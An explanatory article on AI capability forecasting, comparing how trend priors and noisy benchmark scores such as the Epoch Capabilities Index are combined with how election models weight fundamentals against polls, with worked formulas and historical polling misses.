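# Combining compute trends with benchmark results in AI capability forecasts

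## What are the two kinds of evidence, and why compare AI forecasts with election forecasts?

An AI capability forecast estimates what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Forecasters have two kinds of evidence. One is how fast capability, or the computing power behind it, has grown over several years. The other is the latest test scores, which are noisy. Election forecasters have faced a similar problem for decades. They combine slow-moving conditions, such as the state of the economy, with opinion polls, and they have to decide how much weight to give each, both months before the vote and on its eve.

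### One question, several answers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from scores on 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. The index gives each model a single number for general capability. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, people already bet on the question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* Its resolution rule, the stated criterion for settling a forecast question, uses the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026.

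Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the models that set a new ECI record from September 2024 on, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line rises 14 points a year and reaches 169.9 on 31 December. But the best score in the data behind it, which dates from 1 September, was 162.5, almost three points below the line on that date. Someone who started from that score instead and added four months of growth at the same rate would have expected about 167.

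By November the latest score instead implied a higher forecast than the line did. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174. The previous high was 169, and the line was at about 168. Growth at the usual pace from 174 gives 176 by the end of the year, while the line still gives 170.

The question is about the highest score, so the answer can't be lower than a published record, and 170 is now impossible unless Epoch AI revises its numbers. It has done so before. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which was later listed as 169. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists the best score of any model as 173, not 174. Revisions of this size matter less than how a forecaster interprets Fable 5.2's jump. If it reflects faster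 progress, the next models should score high too, but if it was luck, they should fall back towards the trend line. Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that the score was "just one data point". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, has since added a second by placing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. That makes pure luck less likely, although both scores are based largely on the same benchmarks.

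### What the trend and the scores measure

A *structural prior* is a forecast made from slow-moving causes or long trends before the latest direct measurements come in. Epoch AI's line is one example. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives another. It uses only a future model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between competing answers, and then uses that rating to predict the model's score on a harder test. A structural prior like this is attractive because it can be made before the model is tested, but for the same reason it can't take the model's actual results into account.

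Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is the other main kind of evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that it was growing by a factor of four to five each year for leading models. Compute suits long-range forecasting because people can see increases in advance. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes using satellite and permit data to follow data centres still under construction. It adds that compute matters for experiments as well as for large training runs.

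A *benchmark signal* is a published test score used as evidence of *latent capability*, the underlying ability that the test does not measure exactly. In Epoch AI's data, for example, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 answered 92% of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on a mock version of a hard mathematics competition. GPT-4 had one level of ability, but a forecaster could not have inferred it from either score alone. The ECI attempts to estimate that level from many tests at once, using a statistical model that also estimates how hard each test is.

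The resulting scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. A high score also does not guarantee good work outside the tests. Hong tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

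The METR time horizon is easier to picture. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an organisation that tests AI models, and its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Sarma and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon METR estimated at nearly five hours in December 2025. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the METR horizon. If that link still held, 14 points a year would mean nearly three doublings, or about a sevenfold increase. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the ECI did not use METR's tests as inputs at that time, so the two measures did not agree merely because they counted the same results.

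Forecasts usually concern the *frontier*, the highest capability or score that any released system has reached by a given date. On 11 November 2026 the ECI frontier was 174, the highest score among about two hundred models.

### Three ways for a score to mislead

Suppose a forecaster takes today's best score and adds the growth expected by the deadline. The forecast can still miss, for three reasons.

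*Sampling error* is random measurement error that shrinks as more polls or test items are added. A model that can solve 70% of all problems of some type won't necessarily solve exactly 70 of any particular hundred. The standard error of a proportion p over n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for this model is 4.6 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.3 with 400. The same formula applies to a poll of randomly chosen voters.

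*Systematic error* is measurement error that many polls or benchmarks share, so averaging does not remove it. If one candidate's supporters are less willing to answer pollsters, interviewing another thousand people will still undercount them. Similarly, developers can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI then overestimates the model's capability. Companies may also publish only their favorable results. Epoch AI reduces that problem by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both favorable and unfavorable results.

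*Drift* is a real change in the quantity being forecast that happens between now and the deadline and that nobody predicted. In an election, voters can change their minds after a scandal. In AI, a release can move the frontier in a day. Fable 5.2 raised the ECI record by five points, which is more than four months of growth at the trend rate.

Drift depends on *lead time*, the time between making a forecast and the date it is for. A forecast of the year-end ECI has a lead time of 50 days if made on 11 November and a year if made on 1 January. More drift can build up over a year than over 50 days, but a given test score is equally noisy either way. This is the main reason to rely more on the trend when the deadline is far off and more on the latest measurements when it is near. Election models express this as an explicit formula for the weights, the share of the forecast that each source supplies.

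### The parallel with elections

Election forecasters call their structural prior the *fundamentals*: the economy, whether the incumbent is running, presidential approval and past results. The other terms carry over to AI forecasting as follows.

| | Election forecast | AI capability forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Structural prior | Fundamentals | Growth in training compute; the trend of capability over calendar time |
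| Direct measurement | Opinion polls | Benchmark results |
| What lies behind it | Voters' actual intentions | Latent capability |
| Drift | Voters change their minds | Releases stronger or weaker than expected |
| Systematic error | Polls that miss the same kind of voter | Models tuned to the same tests |
| Deadline | Election day | The date in the resolution rule |

The comparison with election forecasts is imperfect, most obviously because Epoch AI's trend line is itself built from older benchmark scores, while economic data don't come from polls.

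Elections are still the better place to learn the method. Academic and media forecasters have published their models, often with daily probabilities, and every election ends in an official count on a known date. Anyone can check what probability a model gave the winner in June and in October, and work out whether the fundamentals or the polls caused its error. AI forecasters never get an official figure for an AI model's true latent capability, so a systematic error in the benchmarks can go unnoticed for years.

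### Judging a forecast

We can check a forecaster's *calibration*, the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, so a single event that fails to happen doesn't prove the forecaster wrong.

The usual single measure of a set of probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

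$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster who gives an 80% chance that the ECI record will exceed 175 by the end of the year scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

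This rule encourages honest forecasts, since a forecaster who believes the chance is 80% gets the best expected score by saying 80%. But the score depends on more than calibration. Someone who gives 80% to many events, and is right about 80% of them, averages 0.16 (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). Someone who could tell in advance which of those events wouldn't happen would be just as well calibrated but score close to zero.

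Many AI forecasts predict a number, such as a score, using a median and an interval around it. The median can be accurate while the interval is badly wrong. Two people might both give a median of 170 for the year-end ECI, one with a 90% interval of 169 to 171 and the other with 163 to 177. If the answer is 174, both medians miss by four points, but only the second interval contains the answer. A forecaster's 90% intervals are calibrated if, over many questions, they contain the answer nine times in ten.

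Published summaries often report only the median. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in a survey of predictions for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. That forecast was the median of the respondents' medians, so its accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show whether the respondents' uncertainty was well calibrated. Epoch AI's trend includes an interval. The 90% range for the next record-setting model, if it appeared on 12 November, was 164.5 to 174.1, and Fable 5.2 scored almost exactly at the upper end. If the interval is calibrated, a result that high should occur about one time in twenty, so this single case doesn't discredit or support it.

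### The kinds of AI forecast that exist

Most public argument about AI forecasts is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a larger and vaguer target than the ECI. In a review published by the policy research organisation RAND in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human authors directed the work and checked the references.

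The review covers five kinds of forecast. Surveys ask experts for dates. In the most recent large survey, in 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey. Prediction markets and crowd platforms pool the guesses of anyone who takes part. Compute-centric models project from processing power, hardware investment and training compute. Their central estimates fall in the 2030s, as do those of the markets. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series such as the METR time horizon. Scenario analysis describes possible futures for planners and doesn't have to give their probabilities.

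Compute-centric models and trend extrapolation are structural priors. Survey respondents and market traders mentally combine trends with recent results, in proportions that nobody can inspect. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this agreement between independent methods as stronger evidence. But the methods' independence is doubtful. In their review, they also describe compute-centric models as shaping expectations across research, industry and government, so some survey respondents and traders have presumably read them.

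Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. In that 2023 survey, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines that outperform humans at every task. Election forecasters don't have this problem, because people agree on what winning an election means.

The review lists a lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's weaknesses. AGI forecasts cannot fill that gap soon, because their lead times are years or decades and forecasters do not agree on a resolution rule. Questions like the one about the year-end ECI resolve within months under a written rule, and a forecaster can answer dozens of them before the first forecast date for AGI arrives.

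## How do election models blend fundamentals with polls?

Academic forecasters of American presidential elections used to publish a single prediction from the fundamentals, usually two or three months before the vote, and had no method for revising it as new polls came in. In 2008 their predictions ranged from a 72% chance that Barack Obama would win to an 83% chance that John McCain would. In *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (2013), the political scientist Drew Linzer proposed a model that starts from such a prediction and revises it with every new state poll. *The Economist* and the website Daily Kos later built presidential forecasts on his model.

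### Linzer's model, step by step

The model begins with a regression, a formula fitted to past results. Linzer used political scientist Alan Abramowitz's Time for Change model, which predicts the national vote for the president's party from economic growth in the second quarter of the election year, the president's approval rating in June, and whether the party has held the White House for two terms or more. Using data from 15 earlier elections, it predicted that Obama would win 54.3% of the two-party vote, which counts only votes for the Democrat and the Republican. He won 53.7%. A version available months earlier, which used first-quarter growth and March approval, predicted 56.8%.

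Presidents win office state by state, so Linzer needed a forecast for each state. He took each state's Democratic share in 2004, added the same national swing to every state (5.5 points in the later forecast), and corrected for the candidates' home states.

He then turned each state forecast into a prior, a probability distribution for the result on election day:

$$\beta_J \sim N\left(\text{logit}(h),\ \frac{1}{\tau}\right)$$

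Here h is the forecast from the fundamentals, J is election day, and β is the state's support for the Democrat on the logit scale, which converts h to log(h/(1 − h)) and keeps vote shares between 0 and 100%. The forecaster chooses τ, the precision of the prior. A higher τ makes the prior narrower and gives the fundamentals more weight. Linzer used 10 with the early forecast and 20 with the late one, which in a closely divided state correspond to standard deviations of about 7.9 and 5.6 points of vote share. He found that values above 20 made the final intervals misleadingly narrow.

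The prior covers election day only, but pollsters interview people months earlier. Linzer connected the two with a random walk, a series in which each day's value equals a neighbouring day's value plus a random step. His walk starts on election day and runs backward:

$$\beta_j \sim N\left(\beta_{j+1},\ \sigma^2\right)$$

The model treats each day's opinion as the next day's opinion plus a random step, whose variance σ² it estimates from the polls. The steps run backward from election day because the fundamentals give some idea of how people will vote, but almost none of how opinion will change before then. A June poll is separated from the vote by well over a hundred random steps, so it influences the forecast less than an equally large poll in October.

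A second backward walk, δ, captures shifts in opinion that affect every state at once, such as the temporary gain a candidate often gets from a party convention. Linzer fixed this term at zero on election day, so the forecast assumes that a national swing away from the prior will fade by then, although the state walks can still reflect a lasting change.

The model adds the polls last, treating each one as a random sample in which the number of Democratic supporters depends on the sample size and on opinion in that state on that day. A new poll moves the estimated path towards its result, and a larger sample moves it further. Through the random walk, the poll also changes the estimates for neighbouring days and election day, and through the national term, it changes those for states without recent polls. No simple formula gives the answer, so a computer draws thousands of possible sets of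 paths, in proportion to how well they fit the prior and the polls. A candidate's chance of winning a state is the share of draws in which the candidate gets more than half of its vote. The chance of winning the presidency is the share of draws in which the candidate wins a majority of electoral votes.

Linzer replayed the 2008 campaign using its 1,731 state polls. Two months before the vote, Obama was polling below the fundamentals forecast in Florida, and the model projected that he would gain. In Indiana he was polling slightly above the fundamentals forecast, which turned out to be 5.5 points too low. The model still projected a gain there, because he was running behind expectations nationally and the national term had to return to zero. Both projections moved towards the actual result.

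Across all states, the late fundamentals forecast missed by 2.6 points on average. Adding every poll up to election day cut this to 1.4 points. Polls taken four months ahead had improved the early forecast by only 0.3 points, and most of the gain came in the last six weeks. Linzer ran this backtest knowing the outcome and checked his choice of τ against the same election, so the figures are better evidence of how the model works than of how it would do in a new race.

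### What the 2020 model added

Linzer's model allows for sampling error and drift but has no term for systematic error. He argued that differences between polling firms mostly cancel out in an average, though averaging does not remove an error that all the firms share. He also found no sign in 2008 that undecided voters had broken heavily towards one side. Even so, as election day approached, his 90% intervals contained the result in fewer than 80% of states, which he attributed mainly to states with few polls.

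In *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) described the version they built for *The Economist*. It keeps the prior on election day and the backward walk but changes how states and polls relate to one another.

In Linzer's model, a national swing moves every state by the same amount on the logit scale. Heidemanns and colleagues instead gave each pair of states its own correlation, calculated from past election results and characteristics such as education. A surprising poll in Wisconsin can then move the forecast for Michigan more than the forecast for Alabama. They set negative correlations to zero and added a constant to every correlation, so that no two states tend to move in opposite directions.

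The model also corrects for differences between individual polls. Some firms' results consistently favour one party, which pollsters call a house effect. Results also vary with whether the firm interviews by telephone or online, whether it counts all adults or only likely voters, and whether it adjusts its sample for party support. The model estimates these effects by comparing polls of the same race.

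Finally, they allowed for an error in each state that affects every poll there and that similar states tend to share. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, write out the full equation. For a state poll i, in simplified notation, it is:

$$\text{logit}(\pi_i) = \mu_{s,t} + e_s + \alpha_i + \sigma\varepsilon_i$$

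The left side is the average support the poll would find if the pollster repeated the interviews many times. On the right, μ is true opinion in state s on day t, e is the error shared by polls of that state, α is the combined effect of the firm and its methods, and the last term is the remaining noise. The poll's actual result also includes sampling error.

The model can separate each polling firm's own bias, α, from public opinion by comparing firms. It can't separate out e, the error that all the polls share. If every poll has a candidate at 52%, true support may be 52%, or it may be 50% with every poll two points too high. The forecaster has to assume a likely size for e based on earlier elections. Its direction is unknown, so the model centres e on zero.

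Assuming that the polls' shared error is centred at zero has a large effect on the headline forecast. Han and colleagues took the 2016 data available 14 days before the vote and assumed instead that the polls leaned towards one party by roughly one point of vote share. This change moved many electoral votes from one candidate to the other. They concluded that a stated chance of 80% or more of a Democratic victory can depend heavily on centring the error at zero.

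### The weight on the polls

A simpler version with one race and one poll average shows where the weights come from. Let θ be a candidate's share of the vote on election day. The fundamentals give a forecast m, whose error has variance P (the square of the standard deviation). P is large when the fundamentals are unreliable.

A poll average y, taken t days before the vote, can differ from θ because of sampling error with variance S, systematic error with variance B, and drift. If drift is modeled as a random walk, each day adds an independent step with variance D, so the drift over t days has variance Dt. If the three errors are independent, their total variance is V = S + B + Dt.

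Now combine the two forecasts, with weight w on the polls and 1 − w on the fundamentals. If the errors of the polls and the fundamentals are also independent, the combined forecast has error variance

$$w^2V + (1-w)^2P$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wV = (1 − w)P. The weight that makes the error smallest is therefore

$$w = \frac{P}{P+V} = \frac{P}{P+S+B+Dt}$$

Bayesian updating gives the same answer when the errors follow bell curves. The combined error then has variance PV/(P + V), which is smaller than either P or V.

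For example, suppose the fundamentals have a standard deviation of 4 points of vote share, so P = 16. Ten polls of 600 people, the median size in Linzer's data, have a combined sampling error of about 0.65 points, so S = 0.4. Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, estimated that polls overstated Democratic support by about two points in both 2016 and 2020. Using two points as the standard deviation of systematic error gives B = 4. This is cautious, since they found no such consistent lean towards either party in the previous three presidential elections. In Linzer's estimates of state opinion, 98% of daily changes were smaller than half a point, which suggests that drift has a daily standard deviation of a little over 0.2 points, so D is about 0.05.

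Suppose also that the fundamentals give the candidate 53% and the polls show 49% throughout the campaign.

| Days before the vote | Drift variance (Dt) | Total poll variance (V) | Weight on polls | Forecast share | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 14.4 | 53% | 50.9% | 2.8 points | 63% |
| 60 | 3 | 7.4 | 68% | 50.3% | 2.2 points | 55% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.45 | 78% | 49.9% | 1.9 points | 47% |

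The candidate goes from a modest favourite to a slight underdog although neither the polls nor the fundamentals have changed. At 200 days the forecast is 1.9 points above the polls. Dividing that gap in proportion to the variances attributes about 1.3 points to future changes in opinion, 0.5 to systematic error and almost nothing to sampling error. So the forecast at 200 days includes a prediction that the candidate will gain in the polls, and the forecast falls if that gain doesn't come.

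The weight on the polls rises as the vote approaches. More polls make S smaller and the passing of time removes Dt, but B remains, so the weight can't exceed P/(P + B), which is 80% here. With no systematic error, the weight would be 97% one day before the vote and would approach 100% as more polls came in. A forecaster who believes that polls can share an error should therefore give the fundamentals some weight even on election morning.

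This conclusion assumes that the two sources' errors are independent, which they may not be. Presidential approval, one of the fundamentals, is itself measured by polls. If some voters avoid pollsters, approval ratings and voting polls could be wrong in the same direction. With a covariance C between the two errors, the best weight on the polls becomes (P − C)/(P + V − 2C). Setting C to 2, a correlation of roughly 0.24, raises that weight the day before the vote from 78% to 85%, because fundamentals that share the polls' errors are less useful as a check on them.

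### Models with and without a dial

In the models of Linzer and *The Economist*, w follows from what the modeller assumes about drift and polling error, and nobody sets it directly. Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the *Economist* model, explains in *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024) that such a forecast may look like a weighted average, but the weighting is "not itself a knob". Anyone who thinks the fundamentals get too much weight has to say which of these assumptions about drift or polling error is wrong.

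In *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024), Gelman distinguishes today's polls, the polls just before the election, and the result. Someone who reads today's polls as a forecast assumes that all three are the same. *The Economist*'s model has one error term for movement between today's polls and the final ones (Dt in the simple formula) and another for the gap between the final polls and the result (B).

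The assumed size of daily swings in opinion matters most early in the campaign. If a forecaster thinks these swings could be twice as large as in the example, so that D is 0.2 instead of 0.05, the weight on the polls falls from 53% to 26% at 200 days before the vote and from 68% to 49% at 60 days. One day before the vote, it hardly changes. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the polls, the fundamentals and the size of polling errors, and still publish quite different probabilities in spring. Gelman's example of a large swing is 1988, when Michael Dukakis had a big lead in the polls and lost decisively to George H. W. Bush. Opinion has moved much less in recent campaigns, and whether to allow for another swing that large was central to a dispute over one forecast in July 2024.

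Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight (538), explicitly averages a snapshot of the race from the polls with a separate forecast from the fundamentals. He writes in *2024 presidential election model methodology update* that his current model is nearly identical to the one he ran at the site in 2020. In *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*, he says the average should put more weight on the more reliable component. The formula above follows the same rule, since w is above one half whenever V is smaller than P. An explicit average makes it easy to see whether a forecaster has followed this rule.

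The balance between polls and fundamentals can be hard to see in a model that doesn't set explicit weights. After Silver left 538, the site used a model of the Gelman type, then switched to explicit weights in August 2024. 538 (2024) explains the change using Pennsylvania on 21 July as an example. Donald Trump led there by 3.9 points in the polls, while the fundamentals predicted a one-point win for Joe Biden. Weighting each by its own uncertainty would have put 74% on the polls and given Trump a lead of 2.6 points. The model gave him a lead of 0.3 points, equivalent to a weight of only about 27% on the polls. Its estimate for Pennsylvania also depended on polls and fundamentals in every other state, through correlations that averaged about 0.8, and 538 found that these had pulled the forecast towards the fundamentals more than it intended.

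Under the new method, the weight on the polls was 65% at 200 days before the vote, 81% at 69 days and 98.5% on election day. The simple formula comes close to these weights if it leaves out systematic error (B = 0). The new model's fundamentals had a standard deviation of 9 points on the margin between the candidates, or 4.5 points of vote share. With that figure and the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives 66%, 84% and 98%. The article confirms that possible polling misses widen the forecast but don't affect the weights. Putting B = 4 back would lower the formula's election-day weight from 98% to 82%. 538 therefore makes almost no use of the fundamentals on election day to correct a shared polling error, although it accepts that one could occur.

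Another drawback of the explicit method, which 538 acknowledges, is that it produces a wider range of outcomes. 538 runs the two forecasts separately and mixes their simulations, so at 200 days 65 of every 100 simulated elections come from the polls and 35 from the fundamentals. Mixing keeps the disagreement between the sources in the final forecast, whereas Bayesian updating treats them as two measurements of one quantity and narrows the range. In the example above, both methods give an average forecast of 50.9% at 200 days, but the standard deviation is 4.4 points with mixing and 2.8 with Bayesian updating. The advantage of mixing is that the forecaster can tell readers exactly how much each source counts on a given day.

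### Learning the weights from the record

So far the forecaster has had to choose P, B and sometimes D in advance. With enough past elections, a model can instead estimate the weights from how well polls and fundamentals predicted the results. Presidential elections are too rare for this to work well, but about 33 Senate seats are contested every two years.

Chen, Garnett and Montgomery, in *Polls, Context, and Time*, used 501 Senate results since 1992 and more than 7,900 polls. Their model has two stages. The first projects each candidate's support to election day with a Gaussian process, a flexible method for fitting curves that also measures their uncertainty:

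$$f(t) = a + bt + \eta(t)$$

Time t is negative before the vote and zero on election day, so a + η(0) is the candidate's support on election day. The line a + bt captures steady gains or losses, and η allows smooth departures from it. Linzer's random walk has no slope. The slope is useful in Senate races, where many voters learn about a challenger only in the last weeks and there may be few polls to track the change. A separate noise term allows polls to vary more than random sampling would explain.

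The second stage is a regression on past election results. It predicts vote shares from the projected support, how strongly the state leans towards either party, and whether the candidate has held elected office, plus an effect for each election year. The coefficients are this model's closest equivalent to weights. Chen and colleagues estimated them separately at seven lead times, from 56 days to zero, using only the polls a forecaster would have had by then. The coefficient on the polls grew as the election approached, and the fundamentals became relatively less important. They estimated this pattern from the past results rather than assuming it.

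The same exercise gives evidence on whether fundamentals still help on election day. The typical error in vote share was 7.5 points for the polling stage alone, 6.0 for Linzer's method adapted to the Senate, and 5.3 for the full model. The comparison with the polling stage is a little unfair, because Chen and colleagues tuned that stage to work well inside the full model, even where this made it fit the polls less closely. A polling stage designed to stand alone would probably have had smaller errors. The second stage can also improve a forecast by correcting the scale of the polls, so some of the gain may not come from the fundamentals.

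*Stacking* assigns weights to several complete models. The forecaster records the probability each model gave to outcomes that were not used to fit it, then picks the weights that would have given the combined forecast the highest average logarithmic score. This score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Suppose that in seven cases out of ten, model A gave the actual outcome a probability of 80% and model B gave it 20%, and that in the other three cases these probabilities were reversed. The best weight on A is 83%, because the combined forecast then gives a 70% chance to the outcome A rates as more likely, which matches how often that outcome occurred.

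One set of model weights for the whole country may be wrong for particular states, but three polls are too few to estimate separate weights for a state. In *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) let the weights differ between states but pull them towards a national average, most strongly where there are few polls. They tested this on the 2016 presidential race with eight models, including the model of Heidemanns and colleagues, the same model without its fundamentals prior, and one that used only the fundamentals. At each date, they estimated the weights from the previous four weeks of polls and predicted the next week's polls.

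Hierarchical stacking outperformed a single set of national weights, fully separate weights for each state, and picking the one best model. Its advantage was largest early in the year, when polls were scarce. Later the models became more alike and the choice of weights mattered less.

Yao and colleagues scored these forecasts against later polls, though, rather than the election result. If all the polls lean the same way, a model that follows them closely predicts next week's polls very well and earns a high weight, even if it is wrong about the vote. Weights learned this way can adapt to drift and to differences between states, but they contain no information about B. To estimate B, forecasters need election results, which come once every four years for presidential races.

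## When did election forecasts miss, and which part failed?

Polls of American elections leaned towards one party by about three points or more in 2016, 2020, 2024 and 2026, and by less than one point in 2018 and 2022. Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026) quotes the figures up to 2024 from a *Washington Post* analysis. Those figures measure error in the margin between the two parties. If a candidate leads a poll by four points and the race ends in a tie, the poll missed the margin by four points and the candidate's vote share by two.

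The quality of a forecast's inputs is hard to judge from whether it named the right winner. In 2016 the prominent forecasters all favoured the loser, although the national polls were among the most accurate since 1936. In 2020 the favourite won, even though the national polls had their largest error in 40 years.

### Polls that missed in the same direction

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, commissioned reviews of both elections. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) found that national polls had Hillary Clinton about three points ahead, and she won the popular vote by two. State polls overstated her margin by 3.0 points on average, but by 6.5 points in Wisconsin, between four and five in Pennsylvania and 3.5 in Michigan. Donald Trump won those three states by a combined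 77,744 votes, which gave him the presidency.

Just before the vote, forecasters gave Clinton anything from a 71% chance to more than 99%. Much of a gap like that can come from whether forecasters assume that polling errors in different states are linked. Suppose a candidate leads by four points in each of three states and loses the election only by losing all three. If the polling error in each state has a standard deviation of five points, the chance of losing any one of them is 21%. The chance of losing all three is about 1% if the errors are independent and 21% if they are identical. Two forecasters using the same polls could therefore give the candidate a 99% and a 79% chance of winning.

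Some of the 2016 miss came from drift rather than systematic error. About 13% of Wisconsin voters decided in the final week, and they favored Trump by nearly 30 points. If earlier polls had these voters evenly split, their decisions added almost four points to his margin, more than half of the Wisconsin miss. At the rate of drift Linzer estimated from the 2008 polls, the margin moves only about 1.2 points in a typical week, so a model using that rate would have given a four-point shift a very low probability. The clearest systematic error was that many state pollsters did not correct for having too many college graduates in their samples. Graduates answer polls more readily than other people and were more likely to support Clinton.

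By 2020 most pollsters had made that correction, but the polls did worse. A second review, *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022), examined more than 2,800 polls. It found that polls from the last two weeks overstated Joe Biden's margin by 3.9 points nationally and 4.3 points in the states. In races for senator and governor, polls overstated the Democrats' margin by 6.0 points. The presidential error was about the same whether measured over the last two weeks, the last week or the last three days, and late deciders split evenly between the candidates, which rules out late changes in voters' preferences as the main cause.

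The task force thought that people who refused to answer polls caused at least some of the error. If Trump's strongest supporters refused most often, a poll could include the right number of Republicans and still underestimate his support. The task force could not prove this because nobody knows how the people who refused voted.

Forecasts that allowed for a large error did reasonably well in 2020. In late August, *The Economist*'s 95% interval for Florida ran from a Biden win by 16 points to a Trump win by 6, as Gelman recalls in *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*. The interval from 538, then run by Nate Silver, ran from Biden by 18 to Trump by 14. Trump won the state by a little over three points, which was within both intervals, though both were centred on a Biden win.

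The direction of the shared error varies between elections. State polls underestimated the Democrats by about two points in 2000 and 2012 and overestimated them in 2016, and Kennedy and colleagues compare the direction in any given year to a coin flip. The *Washington Post* analysis puts the average size of the error over 14 election cycles at two points of margin, or one point of vote share. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 points, whereas estimates from 2016 and 2020 alone suggest about two. With fundamentals accurate to four points, using the longer record in the formula for the weight on the polls raises the maximum weight from 80% to 91%.

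### Fundamentals that promised too much

In 2016 the fundamentals were less favourable to Hillary Clinton than the polls were. In *Forecasting Elections*, a set of slides hosted by George Washington University, a model using only presidential approval and economic growth gave her a 61% chance of winning. Accounting for the lack of an incumbent cut this to 40%, and adding a penalty for a party seeking a third consecutive term cut it to 35%. The slides call the result a toss-up, which in hindsight was a useful warning. But a forecaster who published only one of these three models would have hidden how much the forecast depended on the choice of model.

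Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, argue that most fundamentals forecasts overlook this uncertainty about which model to use, along with two other kinds. The first is uncertainty about the coefficients, which measure how much a point of economic growth is worth in votes. Forecasters have to estimate them from very few elections (16 in the study period, 1952 to 2012), so each estimate has a wide margin of error. The second is uncertainty about how the popular vote translates into electoral votes. A model that predicted the national vote perfectly in 2016 would still have been wrong about the next president, because Clinton won the popular vote but Trump won 306 of the 538 electoral votes.

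Lauderdale and Linzer built a model that includes all three. They concluded that, with predictors of typical quality, a 95% interval should be about plus or minus 7 points of vote share for the national forecast and about plus or minus 10 for a state forecast. A candidate forecast to get 52% of the national vote has a 71% chance of winning it if the interval is plus or minus 7 points, but a forecaster who believed it was plus or minus 3 would say 90%.

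Silver wrote in his July 2024 criticism of 538 that models using fundamentals alone have done little better than a random guess on elections outside the data used to build them. But even a weak forecast can improve an average. *Predicting elections*, a study of the four presidential elections from 2004 to 2016, found that combining polls and expert forecasts with a forecast from the fundamentals reduced the error of the polls by 19%. Four elections are too few to measure that benefit precisely, but they suggest that the common mistake is to treat forecasts from the fundamentals as more precise than they are, and that discarding them would also be a mistake.

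### The dispute of July 2024

In July 2024 the 538 model gave Joe Biden a 53% chance of re-election, while Nate Silver's model gave him 28%. G. Elliott Morris, a co-author of *The Economist*'s 2020 model, had built the 538 model after Silver left the site. Ron Klain, Biden's former chief of staff, cited the 538 forecast as a reason for Biden to stay in the race.

Silver explained his own number with simple arithmetic. Biden trailed by about 2 points in the national polls, and the fundamentals said he should win the popular vote by about 2.5. Silver's model was giving the polls roughly 70% of the weight and the fundamentals 30%:

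$$(-2.0 \times 0.7) + (2.5 \times 0.3) \approx -0.6$$

Biden was therefore heading for a narrow loss in the popular vote. His position in the Electoral College was considerably worse, which is why he had only a 28% chance of winning despite the small deficit.

The inputs at 538 were similar. Its polling forecast had Trump ahead by 1.9 points and its fundamentals forecast had Biden ahead by 3.3, but its combined forecast had Biden ahead by 2.6. Silver inferred that 538 had given the polls a weight of about 15% and the fundamentals about 85%. He objected that 538's own chart showed the fundamentals to be less reliable than the polls, with a range from roughly Trump by 20 to Biden by 30. After Biden's debate with Trump in June, the polls had moved two points towards Trump, but Biden had gained ground in the 538 forecast.

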